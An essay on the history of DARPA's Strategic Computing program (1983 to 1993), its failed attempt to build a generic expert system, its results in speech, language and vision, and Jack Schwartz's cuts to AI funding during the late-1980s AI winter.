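# Alex Roland on AI hype, expert systems and the late-1980s AI winter

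## The Strategic Computing program and its historians

In the Strategic Computing program, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, tried to achieve machine intelligence. The program ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion on top of DARPA's existing spending on computers. Its managers meant to advance chips, computer architecture and artificial intelligence together, as parts of a single system. Many of their hopes for AI rested on expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's facts and rules to problems in one field. The program never achieved machine intelligence, and by its end DARPA had shifted it toward high-performance computing, which is used mainly for scientific and engineering calculations.

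That turn came during an AI winter, a period when funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) follows the program from its conception to its quiet end in June 1993. Alex Roland, a professor of history at Duke University, had earlier written a history of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA. Philip Shiman was his research associate.

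### A commissioned history

DARPA commissioned the book. In March 1992 Keith Uncapher, a DARPA contractor, approached Roland on the advice of two historians who sat on a panel overseeing the project. Roland proposed a 400-page history that would take three years. That November he and Shiman met Stephen Squires, who headed the agency's computing office. Squires wanted a history based mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues and told from their point of view. Roland and Shiman insisted on using other evidence as well. Roland came to think that each side left the meeting believing it had won the argument.

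The same disagreement then arose over the contract. Duke held that the historians owed DARPA their best effort to understand the program, while the agency's contracting agents wanted a manuscript that DARPA found acceptable. The first contract took eight months to settle. A second, signed in February 1995, kept the "best efforts" wording but required the buyer's approval before publication. Squires had lost his post by then, and his successor, Howard Frank, soon decided to cancel. Frank reasoned that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. He relented, then withdrew support again. Roland ended the contract work early, and he and Duke covered the shortfall.

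Shiman left at that point. He had done most of the research and interviewing and had drafted four of the ten chapters, including those on the program's middle years and its disappearance. Roland wrote the conclusion and the chapter on AI.

Roland and Shiman kept control of their conclusions, but they never got the free access to records that DARPA had promised. The agency did not refuse them outright, but by their account its staff could not see why historians wanted files that seemed irrelevant to the story. The computing office had lost many of its records in a move between buildings. Requests for e-mail mostly met with laughter, although Ronald Ohlander, who had managed the program's AI research, printed out his own for them. Better documents came from the attics and garages of former employees, so the record is fullest where somebody had kept papers and chose to share them. Lynn Conway,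 who ran the program in its first years, brought stacks of documents to an interview but would not let the historians read them.

Roland and Shiman also held about seventy interviews. Veterans of the program argued over technical matters but seldom criticized one another on the record. When the project's advisers were asked at one meeting to name a program document that a historian could take at face value, they could not think of one. Roland and Shiman therefore put the most trust in claims that both a document and a witness supported.

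All this makes the book strong on plans, contracts and the views of managers, and weaker on the private reasons behind decisions. It may also be biased for or against DARPA. The contract fight might have soured the authors on the agency, but Roland also became a good friend of Clinton Kelly, who managed the program's robot vehicle, and several participants read the manuscript before publication. The program's cost is also less certain than it looks. In 1998 Roland received two accounting documents through a Freedom of Information request. They add up to $1,000,417,775.68, but he could not tell from them whether the sums were commitments or actual payments. Secret money had also passed in and out of the budget, in amounts that a former DARPA official guessed were about equal.

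### Disappointments before 1983

This had happened in AI before. In the early 1960s, researchers expected computers to translate between languages by looking up words in a dictionary and reconciling the two grammars, but this method left out meaning. Choosing the right sense of a word requires broad knowledge of the world, more than any computer of that decade could store or use. The US government ended all its support for machine translation in 1966.

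DARPA's computing office turned next to speech understanding, starting a five-year program in 1970 on the advice of researchers it already funded. Carnegie Mellon University, which had the largest share of the work, produced two systems, HARPY and Hearsay-II. They brought technical advances, but after five years no machine could understand human speech in anything close to real time. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, canceled the planned follow-on program.

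Missed targets were only part of the reason for the retreat of the 1970s. In the 1960s DARPA had funded a few university laboratories generously and asked little about how they used the money. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that the agency "didn't have any control over the money they'd given us". The Vietnam War turned Congress against this arrangement. The Mansfield amendment of 1970 barred the Defense Department from basic research without a direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department continued to follow it. Heilmeier asked how he would measure each proposal's success and what its milestones were. When a group of AI researchers told him his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions, he called the idea irresponsible. At the start of the decade the computing office spent about 60 percent of its money on basic research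 and 40 percent on applied work, and under Heilmeier those proportions roughly reversed.

Roland hesitantly calls this period "AI winter, or at least AI autumn", and his hesitation seems right. Failed promises gave Heilmeier grounds for cutting speech research, but Congress, given its mood at the time, would probably have reduced funding for open-ended research even if the speech machines had worked. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than machine translation that overpromising alone causes an AI winter.

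### The launch

Robert Kahn became head of the computing office in 1979, determined to restore what the field had lost, and made a larger budget a condition of taking the job. He had helped design the ARPANET, DARPA's pioneering computer network, and had worked out the protocols of the internet with Vinton Cerf. Kahn believed that three fields were ready for large advances: chips with ever more transistors, computers with many processors working at once, and AI, which expert systems had recently brought back into favor. He thought American universities had more talent in these fields than 1970s funding had been able to employ.

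DARPA was well suited to acting on such a belief. The government had created it after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and it had stayed small. In 1981 it had 147 staff and a budget of $576 million, or more than $7 million for each program manager. These managers paid universities and companies to develop an idea to a proof of concept, then looked for a military service or a manufacturer to continue the work.

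Two outside events made a much bigger program possible. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and began a large military buildup, asking for $32.6 billion more in the 1982 defense budget on top of the increase Jimmy Carter had proposed. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation, a ten-year project to build computers with human intelligence. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in memory chips, and many in Congress feared a repeat in computing. Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, thought DARPA's request for $50 million to start Strategic Computing was too low.

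Kahn and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from July 1981, were less alarmed, though they were the ones asking for the money. They went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind in AI and taking the wrong approach. Cooper later told the historians that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. Reagan signed the appropriation on December 8, 1983.

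The final plan, dated October 28, 1983, presented the program as a pyramid. Infrastructure, such as shared networks and research computers, formed the base. Chips came next, then the new computer architectures that would use them, then AI (vision, speech, natural language and expert systems). Three military applications were above AI, and "a broad base of machine intelligence technology" was at the top. Faster chips would make faster machines possible, and these could run AI programs that had been too demanding before. Unlike ordinary research funding, the program was intended to manage all these layers at once and fit them together. Roland and Shiman call this "connection", meaning the integration of people, components and users into one working system.

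Each military service got an application. The autonomous land vehicle was to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, find its own way around obstacles, scout a target and report back. Its vision system alone would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at a time when conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. A draft from May 1983 had an underwater vehicle instead of the land vehicle. The pilot's associate was to help a pilot with everything from navigation to tactics, fast enough to be useful in combat. The battle management system, planned for the navy, was to infer the enemy's strength from incomplete information, propose strikes, simulate their results and explain its reasoning to the commander.

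### Kahn and Cooper

Kahn had not wanted to promise any of these machines by a fixed date. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, he asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years to support the three ripe fields, and said that one or two specific applications might get properly under way in that time. He wanted a "technology base", a broad stock of people, tools and results that would lead to applications. He argued that research at the edge of knowledge changes direction as researchers learn more. He liked to compare it to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could hardly have described the American West before they had crossed it.

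Cooper had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and worked in industry, and he thought too much of DARPA's computing money ended in academic paper studies. He also had to get the budget through Congress, where members and their aides had told him privately that they could support a program costing hundreds of millions of dollars if he brought a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper took that to mean naming the military products and setting dates and measures of progress. Kahn's colleagues complained that Cooper was treating research like the Apollo program, in which engineers had known the destination and most of the route from the start.

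Both men expected better computers to lead to useful weapons, but they disagreed about whether anyone could predict which ones, and when. If Kahn was right, a promise with a date was a guess, and researchers working to meet it might miss better opportunities. But without such promises, Congress could not tell slow progress from none, the same objection Heilmeier had raised in the 1970s.

The drafts show Cooper's growing influence. Kahn's version of May 1983 included the pyramid and three applications, but assigned the applications only $130.5 million of the $689 million in its first phase. Then Kahn went into the hospital for surgery, and Cooper had Conway, newly arrived from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, rewrite the plan. In her version the applications determined what the AI had to do, the AI determined the architecture, and the architecture determined the chips. Cooper still wanted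 time lines, so Kahn collected forecasts from researchers around the country and supplied them on condition that the document carry no author's name.

The plan that went to Congress therefore contained both Kahn's pyramid, in which progress rose from the base, and Cooper's time lines, in which military goals with set dates drove it. Roland regards the two as incompatible. A team building the land vehicle had to start designing before the vision research it depended on existed. It could count on that research arriving on schedule only if the research was not very adventurous. Otherwise, the team would have to build with technology already on the market, and the vehicle would not draw new work out of the laboratories.

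The quarrel soon affected how DARPA organized the program. In 1984 Cooper moved it from Kahn's office to his own, and by November DARPA also had a new Engineering Applications Office. By then the three applications had become five programs, and managers outside Kahn's office ran four of them. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left DARPA in 1985 without agreeing on how to join the parts.

In his conclusion, Roland judges Kahn's view more realistic in retrospect. Military planning aids succeeded because planning software had become good enough, while the land vehicle fell short of its goals because machine vision had not. This particular judgment rests on which applications worked and hardly at all on either man's testimony. It is therefore little affected by the historians' greater contact with Kahn, who commented on an early draft and was interviewed four times, while Cooper was interviewed once.

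### The panel of 1984

Within a year of Strategic Computing's launch, AI researchers were worrying about a crash. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the danger at its 1984 conference, and *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it with a worst case, set five years ahead, in which Strategic Computing "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Fifth Generation goes nowhere, every start-up company fails, and researchers hurry to rename their projects because nobody will pay for anything connected with AI. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter". He did not think this or even a milder version was likely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

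Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He admitted that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier about promising too much, and that he had still not done what he promised. He feared the large companies, not the press coverage. The companies were setting up AI groups with hardly any trained people, and he predicted that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. He also reported a DARPA representative's remark that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it. Meanwhile, start-ups and big companies were drawing people away from the hard scientific problems that had to be solved to fulfill the boom's promises.

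Ohlander, answering for DARPA, laid out possible futures ranging from uninterrupted growth to a shakeout to McDermott's worst case. He then described the AI programs that the army, navy and air force were starting alongside DARPA's own. He said that the officials in charge were level-headed and that few people in government expected more than the technology could deliver. In his experience, government funding was hard to start but, once started, was likely to continue for a while.

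## The attempt to build a generic expert system

All three of Strategic Computing's military applications depended on expert systems. Other branches of AI would let a machine see, hear or read, and expert systems would let it reason about what it took in. In 1984, Ohlander told the AI conference that few people in government expected too much. That year he also hired two companies to build an expert system general enough to serve almost any application.

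### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts about a subject and the rules of thumb that specialists use, often in "if ... then" form. The inference engine applies those rules to a particular case. An ordinary program may contain the same knowledge, but its programmers decide in advance how the program will use it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) gave the example of payroll software, which contains many tax rules but could not give tax advice unless somebody recoded it.

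Suppose that a naval headquarters has a very small expert system with three rules:

1. If a ship's main pump has failed and there is no spare aboard, the ship needs repair in port.
2. If a ship needs repair in port, it cannot sail tomorrow.
3. If a ship has a mission tomorrow and cannot sail, the mission needs another ship.

Forward chaining starts from the known facts. An officer enters that a frigate has a failed pump, no spare and a mission tomorrow. The first rule applies, so the engine adds "needs repair in port" to its list of facts. That makes the second rule apply, and then the third, and the engine outputs that the mission needs another ship.

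Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether tomorrow's mission needs another ship. The engine searches for a rule that could settle the question and finds the third. That rule depends on whether the frigate can sail, so the engine works back to the second rule and then the first. It prompts the officer for information about the pump and the spare only after reaching the first rule. It skips the radar because no rule connects the radar to the question. With either method, the engine can explain its answer by listing the rules it used.

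Now suppose a ship at the next pier has a pump to lend. Any officer would think of borrowing it, but the program would still call for another ship, because none of its rules mentions borrowing. Such a rule is easy to add without changing the engine, which is much of the design's appeal, but somebody has to think of it first.

### DENDRAL, MYCIN and XCON

DENDRAL, which many regard as the first expert system, identified molecules from laboratory measurements. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, took the problem from the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who was working on how a NASA spacecraft might recognize life on Mars. Lederberg already had a procedure for listing every possible molecule with a given chemical formula. Feigenbaum's team interviewed him and the chemist Carl Djerassi about how they narrowed down the possibilities, and turned their answers into rules. Feigenbaum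 and his colleagues presented the work in 1968. He drew from it what he called "the knowledge principle", that a program's success depends above all on how much expert knowledge it contains and how good that knowledge is.

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers began in 1972, diagnosed blood infections and recommended treatment. It reasoned by backward chaining. Doctors' rules often only suggest a conclusion, so MYCIN expressed confidence as a number between –1 and 1. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, note that such early methods sometimes gave anomalous results in important cases. MYCIN also took a lot of work to build. Roland reports twenty person-years for 475 rules, and *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) gives about twenty person-years and 500 rules.

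The business case for expert systems came from XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose their computers' components from a long list, and someone had to check that each order would make a working machine. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (not Drew McDermott of the 1984 panel) wrote XCON, originally called R1, to do this. McDermott (1980) explains in *R1* that the program took a customer's order and produced diagrams of the finished system. Its rules were specific enough that it could reach an acceptable arrangement without trying alternatives.

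By the middle of the 1980s Digital estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year. *A brief history of AI* (2021) instead reports $40 million of added revenue over nearly four years. These look like two versions of the same number. If the second is right, the benefit was added revenue rather than savings, and only about a quarter as large a year. Either way, a large manufacturer was using AI in its everyday business.

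In September 1983 the CBS Evening News reported that PROSPECTOR, an expert system with the knowledge of nine geologists, had helped a company find molybdenum in Washington State. Companies rushed to buy expert systems, and new firms offered students $30,000 salaries to leave graduate school.

### From shells to a generic system

Few customers could spend twenty person-years on every new subject, so Stanford's researchers removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and kept the rest as a shell named EMYCIN. It included an inference engine, a format for rules and ways of getting data in and out. A developer only had to add the facts and rules of a new field, so the same engine could be used for pumps as well as infections.

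Strategic Computing was meant to go further, producing software "substantially independent of particular applications". Roland calls this a generic expert system, though he did not find that phrase in DARPA's documents. In his September 1982 proposal, Kahn already referred to "generic" AI applications, and the next draft called for more sophisticated "empty" expert systems for military use.

Saul Amarel, a Rutgers AI researcher who ran DARPA's computing office from 1985 to 1987, objects that "generic expert system" is a contradiction in terms, since nobody is an expert in everything. Roland replies that people can learn a general skill, such as deductive logic, and then the facts of a particular field. A machine could likewise have a general engine and a replaceable knowledge base.

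That answers the objection to the wording, but Amarel also had a practical one. He thought that no single mechanism could solve every problem, and that the right one depended on what people knew about the problem and how they represented it. Similarly, in a passage that Fikes and Garvey quote, MYCIN developers Bruce Buchanan and Ted Shortliffe had observed that a program whose rules all have the same form cannot distinguish a chance association from a cause or a definition. A diagnostic program may work without this distinction, but a planning program needs it to predict what an action will cause.

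The plan's targets were also far beyond anything in use. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 rules a second. The plan promised cooperating systems with 30,000 rules, firing 12,000 a second.

Better chips and parallel machines might provide the speed, but people would still have to write the rules. At MYCIN's rate of about 24 rules per person-year, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. The comparison is harsh, because MYCIN's builders were inventing their methods as they went, and later teams worked much faster. Fikes and Garvey report that in a DARPA program that began in 1997, teams of specially trained engineers produced about 10,000 formal statements of knowledge a year. But their tasks were set in advance, and the expense led DARPA to look for ways for experts to enter their knowledge themselves.

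### Teknowledge and IntelliCorp

Ohlander advertised for proposals in February 1984, received fifty and recommended six. Five were for particular features, such as explaining conclusions or reasoning under uncertainty. The sixth, for a general tool, came from the start-up Teknowledge. Conway insisted on a second attempt at a general tool, and Ohlander chose another start-up, IntelliCorp. Funding two companies was a weak hedge, because both were near Stanford, had Feigenbaum's backing and had products descended from MYCIN.

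Teknowledge had earned most of its income from consulting. Its chief scientist, Frederick Hayes-Roth, had worked on Carnegie Mellon's speech program in the 1970s. DARPA budgeted $1.8 million over two years for his new system, ABE, which was more a framework for joining programs than a shell. Developers were to use it to combine modules that reasoned in different ways or were written in different programming languages, including existing software. One of its tools was the blackboard, which came from the Hearsay-II speech system. A blackboard is a shared store where each module posts its results and finds what it needs, so developers can build the modules separately.

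IntelliCorp started in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, selling biologists online access to a program that helped them plan gene-cloning experiments. Sales were slow, and Feigenbaum suggested developing EMYCIN into a general-purpose shell. The company hired Richard Fikes, who later co-authored the 2020 history, to lead the work. The result, the Knowledge Engineering Environment (KEE), went on sale in late 1983, just as the company was running out of money.

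DARPA's first contract with IntelliCorp, for almost $1.3 million, asked for a successor to KEE with a very long list of abilities. Researchers had worked on all of them before, but nobody had tried to put them all into one piece of software. The naval example gives an idea of what this involved:

- If a sailor found a spare pump, the system would have to withdraw its call for another ship, along with every conclusion that rested on it. This is truth maintenance.
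- It would have to assume that a frigate carried the usual equipment unless someone told it otherwise, which is default reasoning.
- It would have to compare several hypothetical situations, such as tomorrow's plans with and without the frigate.

Each of these is hard alone, and they complicate one another. New information about the pump might invalidate an assumption in one hypothetical plan but not in another, and the system would have to track both. The contract also required automatic planning, a blackboard and help with collecting knowledge from experts. IntelliCorp also had to help other contractors run the software on their new machines and adapt it to their applications.

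DARPA renewed both contracts in 1986, although neither company was close to a generic system. ABE then arrived late and did less than Teknowledge had promised. The company's research division, which had never built software this complex, stalled and went through a painful reorganization. Hayes-Roth took responsibility and returned to consulting. He concluded that combining different components, which ABE was supposed to make much easier, would for the near term require "intelligence on the part of developers".

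ABE's programming language was also a problem. Teknowledge had written ABE in LISP, the usual language of AI research, but General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main investors, wanted expert systems in the more common language C. Kahn's draft of May 1983 had promised support for C, but the second contract ruled out paying for the conversion. Hayes-Roth points out that developers used ABE for a prototype of a naval campaign simulator and to model and assemble the Pilot's Associate. But Roland reports that Teknowledge never produced a version that would work in the program's applications, so developers probably used ABE only for prototypes.

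IntelliCorp got somewhat further, building a demonstration system with much of what DARPA had asked for. Later versions of KEE could compare hypothetical situations and explain their conclusions. But Fikes left in October 1987 for a post at Stanford, hoping for steadier funding. After that, individual researchers concentrated on their own parts of the system, and nobody worked on fitting them together. The company sold the resulting product, World KEE, to a limited number of customers. Like Teknowledge, it ended up earning most of its income by designing systems for individual clients.

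Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in September 1987, refused to support either tool beyond fiscal 1990, but three years of work had already failed to produce a generic system, so money does not explain all of the failure. Fikes and Garvey point to a more basic difficulty. Most languages for representing knowledge have a logic that suits any subject, but each subject needs its own vocabulary and stock of knowledge. Supplying these became a serious bottleneck as systems grew. A shell gave developers the part of an expert system that was easiest to reuse, but left them most of the work of supplying the vocabulary and knowledge.

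Hayes-Roth's writing shows how expectations fell. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he gave the program's goal as 10,000 rules or more, a third of the original figure. He still hoped to increase speed at least a hundredfold. If he was counting from the 50 to 100 rules a second in the original plan, that meant 5,000 to 10,000 rules a second, not far below the first target. So the early reduction in goals was mostly in the amount of knowledge.

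When he revised the article for the 1992 edition, he made no predictions about speed. He wrote that the field still had no precise account of which problems rule-based systems could solve, and no theory of how to organize knowledge so that larger systems would remain intelligible. In 1993 he judged that the current technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence", but he thought knowledge-based systems had a permanent place in industry. Feigenbaum also eventually conceded that the first generation had been narrow, brittle and isolated.

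### Speech, language and vision

Speech recognition did better than the plan promised. The target was a system that could recognize 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, with moderate background noise. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon's system could recognize 250 words, but systems that met the target were running by the end of the program.

Speech recognition worked quite differently from an expert system. Researchers divided spoken English into 48 sounds plus silence, and used statistical models to estimate how likely a stretch of signal was to represent each sound. They also collected statistics on which words tend to occur together. "Right" and "write" sound the same, but a program with many examples of "turn right" and hardly any of "turn write" can choose between them. Much of this knowledge came from recorded speech, so nobody had to extract it from an expert rule by rule,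 and faster computers helped considerably.

Programs for understanding English sentences also beat their targets for vocabulary and error rate. One of them, IRUS, had a vocabulary of about 4,500 words in 1986 and could answer naval officers' questions in the terms they normally used. Some language systems could explain their reasoning. This feature came from expert-system research, but developers had to design it separately for each program.

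Vision fell furthest short of the plan. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the autonomous land vehicle and tested it near Denver. In May 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometer at less than four kilometers an hour. By November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometers an hour on the road and could steer around plastic trash cans, but the plan had called for up to 60 kilometers an hour across open country. Shadows, dirt on the pavement and low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface all confused its vision system.

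The engineers had hoped for one road-following program that would work everywhere. The University of Maryland's first version sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat. A third version could handle hills but not curves, and a fourth solved that problem but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. In 1991 Carnegie Mellon's researchers, who had their own vehicle and several more years of experience, still believed that no single system could handle every kind of road.

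These results strengthen Roland's conclusion that a generic expert system was impossible with the knowledge of the time. The failure of two inexperienced companies from the same circle would be weak evidence on its own, but the vision researchers, a different group working on a different problem, also found that they had to build software for particular conditions.

DARPA canceled the land vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase. The army had never shown much interest in it. A Good Science Project account of the program is more favorable, stressing that the vehicle passed its early demonstrations and pushed vision research toward practical use. Carnegie Mellon's later vehicles support that view. In 1995 one of them drove itself for 98 percent of a trip from Washington to San Diego. However, much of that progress came from neural networks, programs that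 learn from examples, and Strategic Computing had given them little weight.

### Planning systems in use

The most useful expert systems did one job for one customer. At Pearl Harbor, the navy's FRESH (Force Requirements Expert System) tracked which ships in the Pacific Fleet were ready for duty and helped the staff assign them. Its developers set up a test version near the operational headquarters and gave it the same data the headquarters received. Experienced officers tried it and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the navy was using FRESH routinely, and it could do in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours.

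The Pilot's Associate was more ambitious, with five expert systems that had to cooperate in a cockpit. At a demonstration in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evading an attack, but it needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of simulated flight. According to the Good Science Project, the combined systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and Lockheed's engineers had to find a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do. No pilot's associate had entered operational use by the end of the 1990s.

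The largest claim for any of this work concerns DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the US military used to check its transport plans during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites a 1994 report in which the US Department of Commerce said that DART had repaid everything the government had spent on AI research over thirty years. Tate was introducing a collection of papers from the research initiative that produced DART, and he gives no figures for the savings. Fikes and Garvey, who are also sympathetic, say only that the savings were significant, but they do report that DART cut the time for feasibility checks from four days to hours.

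Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit for DART, which came from a follow-on program that DARPA ran with an air force laboratory from 1989. The tool was much more modest than a generic expert system. People still wrote the transport plans and used DART to check whether the plans would work.

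## Jack Schwartz's cuts and the move to high-performance computing

Jack Schwartz became head of DARPA's computing office in autumn 1987. He was a mathematician at New York University, where he had founded the computer science department and started a project to build a parallel computer, with many processors working at the same time. He had no enthusiasm for running a government office. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official and an old friend, had asked him to help find a successor to Saul Amarel, and Schwartz took the job himself when the chosen candidate backed out.

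Shortly before Schwartz started at DARPA, an IBM executive told him that the company had to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. Strategic Computing had $132 million for 1988. Schwartz concluded that DARPA could not push technology wherever it liked, though he thought many of its managers believed it could. He compared those managers to swimmers, who pick a destination and struggle toward it against the currents. He wanted the agency to behave like a surfer and wait for a wave, meaning a field already moving fast, where a modest sum could have a large effect.

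Like Schwartz, Robert Kahn had preferred following good research to aiming at fixed targets. But Kahn had thought AI was one of the fields ready for large advances, and Schwartz did not.

### The case against AI funding

Schwartz thought machine intelligence was possible in theory but far from ready. In "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence", an article in the 1987 encyclopedia to which Frederick Hayes-Roth also contributed, he wrote that AI had yet to demonstrate "any unifying principles of self organization". This meant, roughly, general methods a machine could use to organize its knowledge without a programmer arranging it anew for each subject. Until AI had such principles, every application was a separate adaptation of assorted ideas.

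Schwartz was hardest on expert systems. He thought they worked because their builders had narrowed the problem and programmed it cleverly, so their success was not a sign of progress toward general intelligence. He suggested that AI might need many specialized programs, each imitating one kind of reasoning where an efficient method existed. That left little hope for a generic expert system.

His other objection was that AI's algorithms handled small problems but failed on large ones. A common reason is combinatorial explosion. A planning program that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible plans to search, and every further step multiplies that number by ten. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore search only three steps further in the same time. Schwartz agreed that computers were too slow for AI, but he thought the lack of good concepts mattered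 more.

Schwartz did not believe that money could supply ideas. "If you don't have the idea," he told Roland and Shiman, "you can't create it by a crash program." The Chinese emperors had hired the best doctors they could find, he said, and their children still died of diseases that nobody understood. He also compared pursuing AI to rowing to the moon, which no number of oarsmen could do.

John McCarthy of Stanford, the inventor of LISP, disputed the article in *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), which includes a draft letter to Schwartz. McCarthy took Schwartz to mean that AI researchers should choose sharply defined problems and solve them mathematically. He replied that too few of the mechanisms of intelligence correspond to problems that anyone can solve that way.

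His example was chess. A program can stop examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered. If it tries the most promising moves first, this shortcut reduces the number of final positions it must examine to about the square root, for example from a million to a thousand. McCarthy had thought of the idea in 1956 while working on chess programs. When the computer scientist Donald Knuth later analyzed it mathematically, he assumed that the program tried moves in random order, which McCarthy considered almost entirely beside the point.

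McCarthy also denied that combinatorial explosion was the main obstacle. He argued that AI programs were limited less by speed than by a vocabulary too narrow to express the common sense and specialized knowledge they needed. He had made this complaint in 1983 about MYCIN, which Schwartz also criticized in his article.

McCarthy's diagnosis of expert systems seems better than Schwartz's. A faster computer would not have given the naval program the missing knowledge about borrowing a pump. The chess example is less damaging to Schwartz. It counts against a purely mathematical approach, but a program full of chess knowledge is also the kind of specialized system he expected AI to produce.

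Both men thought that AI needed new concepts, so their disagreement mattered less for the large engineering contracts than for basic research. The story of the emperors is a good argument against spending more on an approach that does not work, but a poor one against basic AI research, which Schwartz also cut.

### The reviews

Before Schwartz arrived, Allen Sears, a naval officer with a doctorate in computer science, supervised the expert-system contracts loosely. About twice a year he gathered his project leaders, often at a resort, and had each report to the others. Few program managers knew every field well enough to judge the reports, and the researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of the person who funded them. But a manager learned a good deal by watching who was nervous and whether the audience was interested.

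Richard Fikes, then at IntelliCorp, recalled a meeting on Schwartz's first trip to the West Coast. Schwartz sat at one end of a large hotel dining hall with Robert Simpson, who had taken over expert systems from Sears. Each project leader came in alone, stood at the far end and had at most fifteen minutes to justify his funding. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque" and was sure that Schwartz had come to kill the programs.

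Before visiting Carnegie Mellon, Schwartz asked to see what the researchers had achieved with three years of Strategic Computing money. Allen Newell and Raj Reddy led a half-hour briefing with measurements of progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and language processing. Schwartz replied that he saw no improvement at all. When they asked what he meant, he said he had seen no new ideas. He was judging them on concepts rather than the performance they had measured. One of the researchers concluded that they would have failed whatever they presented.

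These recollections come from people whose funding was at risk. Edward Feigenbaum, who became IntelliCorp's chairman in 1988, had as much reason to complain, but he remembered Schwartz as fair and stayed friendly with him. His account makes it harder to believe that Schwartz was simply hostile to everyone in the field, though it does not contradict what Fikes said about the dining hall.

### What Schwartz cut and what he kept

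Schwartz combined the Strategic Computing money with the office's basic research money. Amarel had kept the two separate in his reviews. By the summer of 1988, Schwartz had divided the whole program into four new areas. The largest covered parallel computers, chips and the software to run them. A second covered AI, robotics and the military applications, and the other two were networking and manufacturing.

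In 1987, Amarel's last year, the office budgeted $47 million for AI and robotics. By 1989 that had fallen by about a third, to under $31 million. The 1986 budget for expert systems was $3.6 million. Amarel raised it to $5.2 million for 1988, and Schwartz cut it to $3 million by 1990. These figures are projections from the office's budget reviews, and Roland and Shiman did not determine exactly what the office spent.

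Federal totals show a smaller drop, at least at first. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, while its applied AI research rose from $135.5 million to $151 million. But the applied figures include all of Strategic Computing, including its work on chips and parallel machines. Without that program, DARPA's applied AI funding also fell, from $43.5 million to $36 million. Civilian agencies increased their spending on basic AI research by $8.5 million, so the federal total for basic research hardly changed. The figures stop in 1988, too early to show most of Schwartz's effect.

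Schwartz eliminated one application outright, the autonomous land vehicle, but he kept or expanded other work. He gave more money to speech recognition, which was making progress toward standard tests for comparing systems. He also increased the budget of NavLab, Carnegie Mellon's robot vehicle, partly because of the prestige of Takeo Kanade, the professor behind it. Carnegie Mellon, which had received the harsh review, therefore got more money for two of the three lines of work it had presented. Schwartz also kept AirLand Battle Management, a planning system for army staffs, which the army liked and was due to take over by 1990.

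Schwartz also started separate programs for neural networks, machine learning, and measuring progress in AI. He wrote an essay on the revival of neural networks, "The New Connectionism", for the Daedalus issue *Artificial Intelligence*. Neural networks were a good choice, since most of today's AI relies on them, but the revival grew very slowly, and DARPA's high-performance computing program soon overshadowed it.

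Roland explains what the cuts did to the original plan using the term "reverse salient", which he takes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology. A reverse salient is a component that lags behind and holds back the whole system, as generic expert systems did here. Engineers can concentrate their effort on such a component or change the system's purpose. By declining to spend more on expert systems, Schwartz gave up the plan's route to its military applications and to machine intelligence. Roland leaves open whether Kahn, in the same position, would have tried to rescue expert systems or revised the goal.

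### Resistance inside DARPA

In November 1987, Simpson and Sears phoned Reddy, who was also president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, to ask for help. DARPA's leadership wanted to know what AI had accomplished, how to measure its progress, what breakthroughs the next decade might bring and how much they would cost. George Heilmeier had asked much the same questions in the 1970s.

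Simpson compiled a list of more than eighty AI systems that were in use or had reached the prototype stage. He liked to say that the price of one bomber would pay for ten years of AI research. Schwartz was unmoved. Fields was too at first, and he shared responsibility for the cuts because he pressed Schwartz to cut AI and the applications further. Simpson eventually persuaded Fields to restore much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

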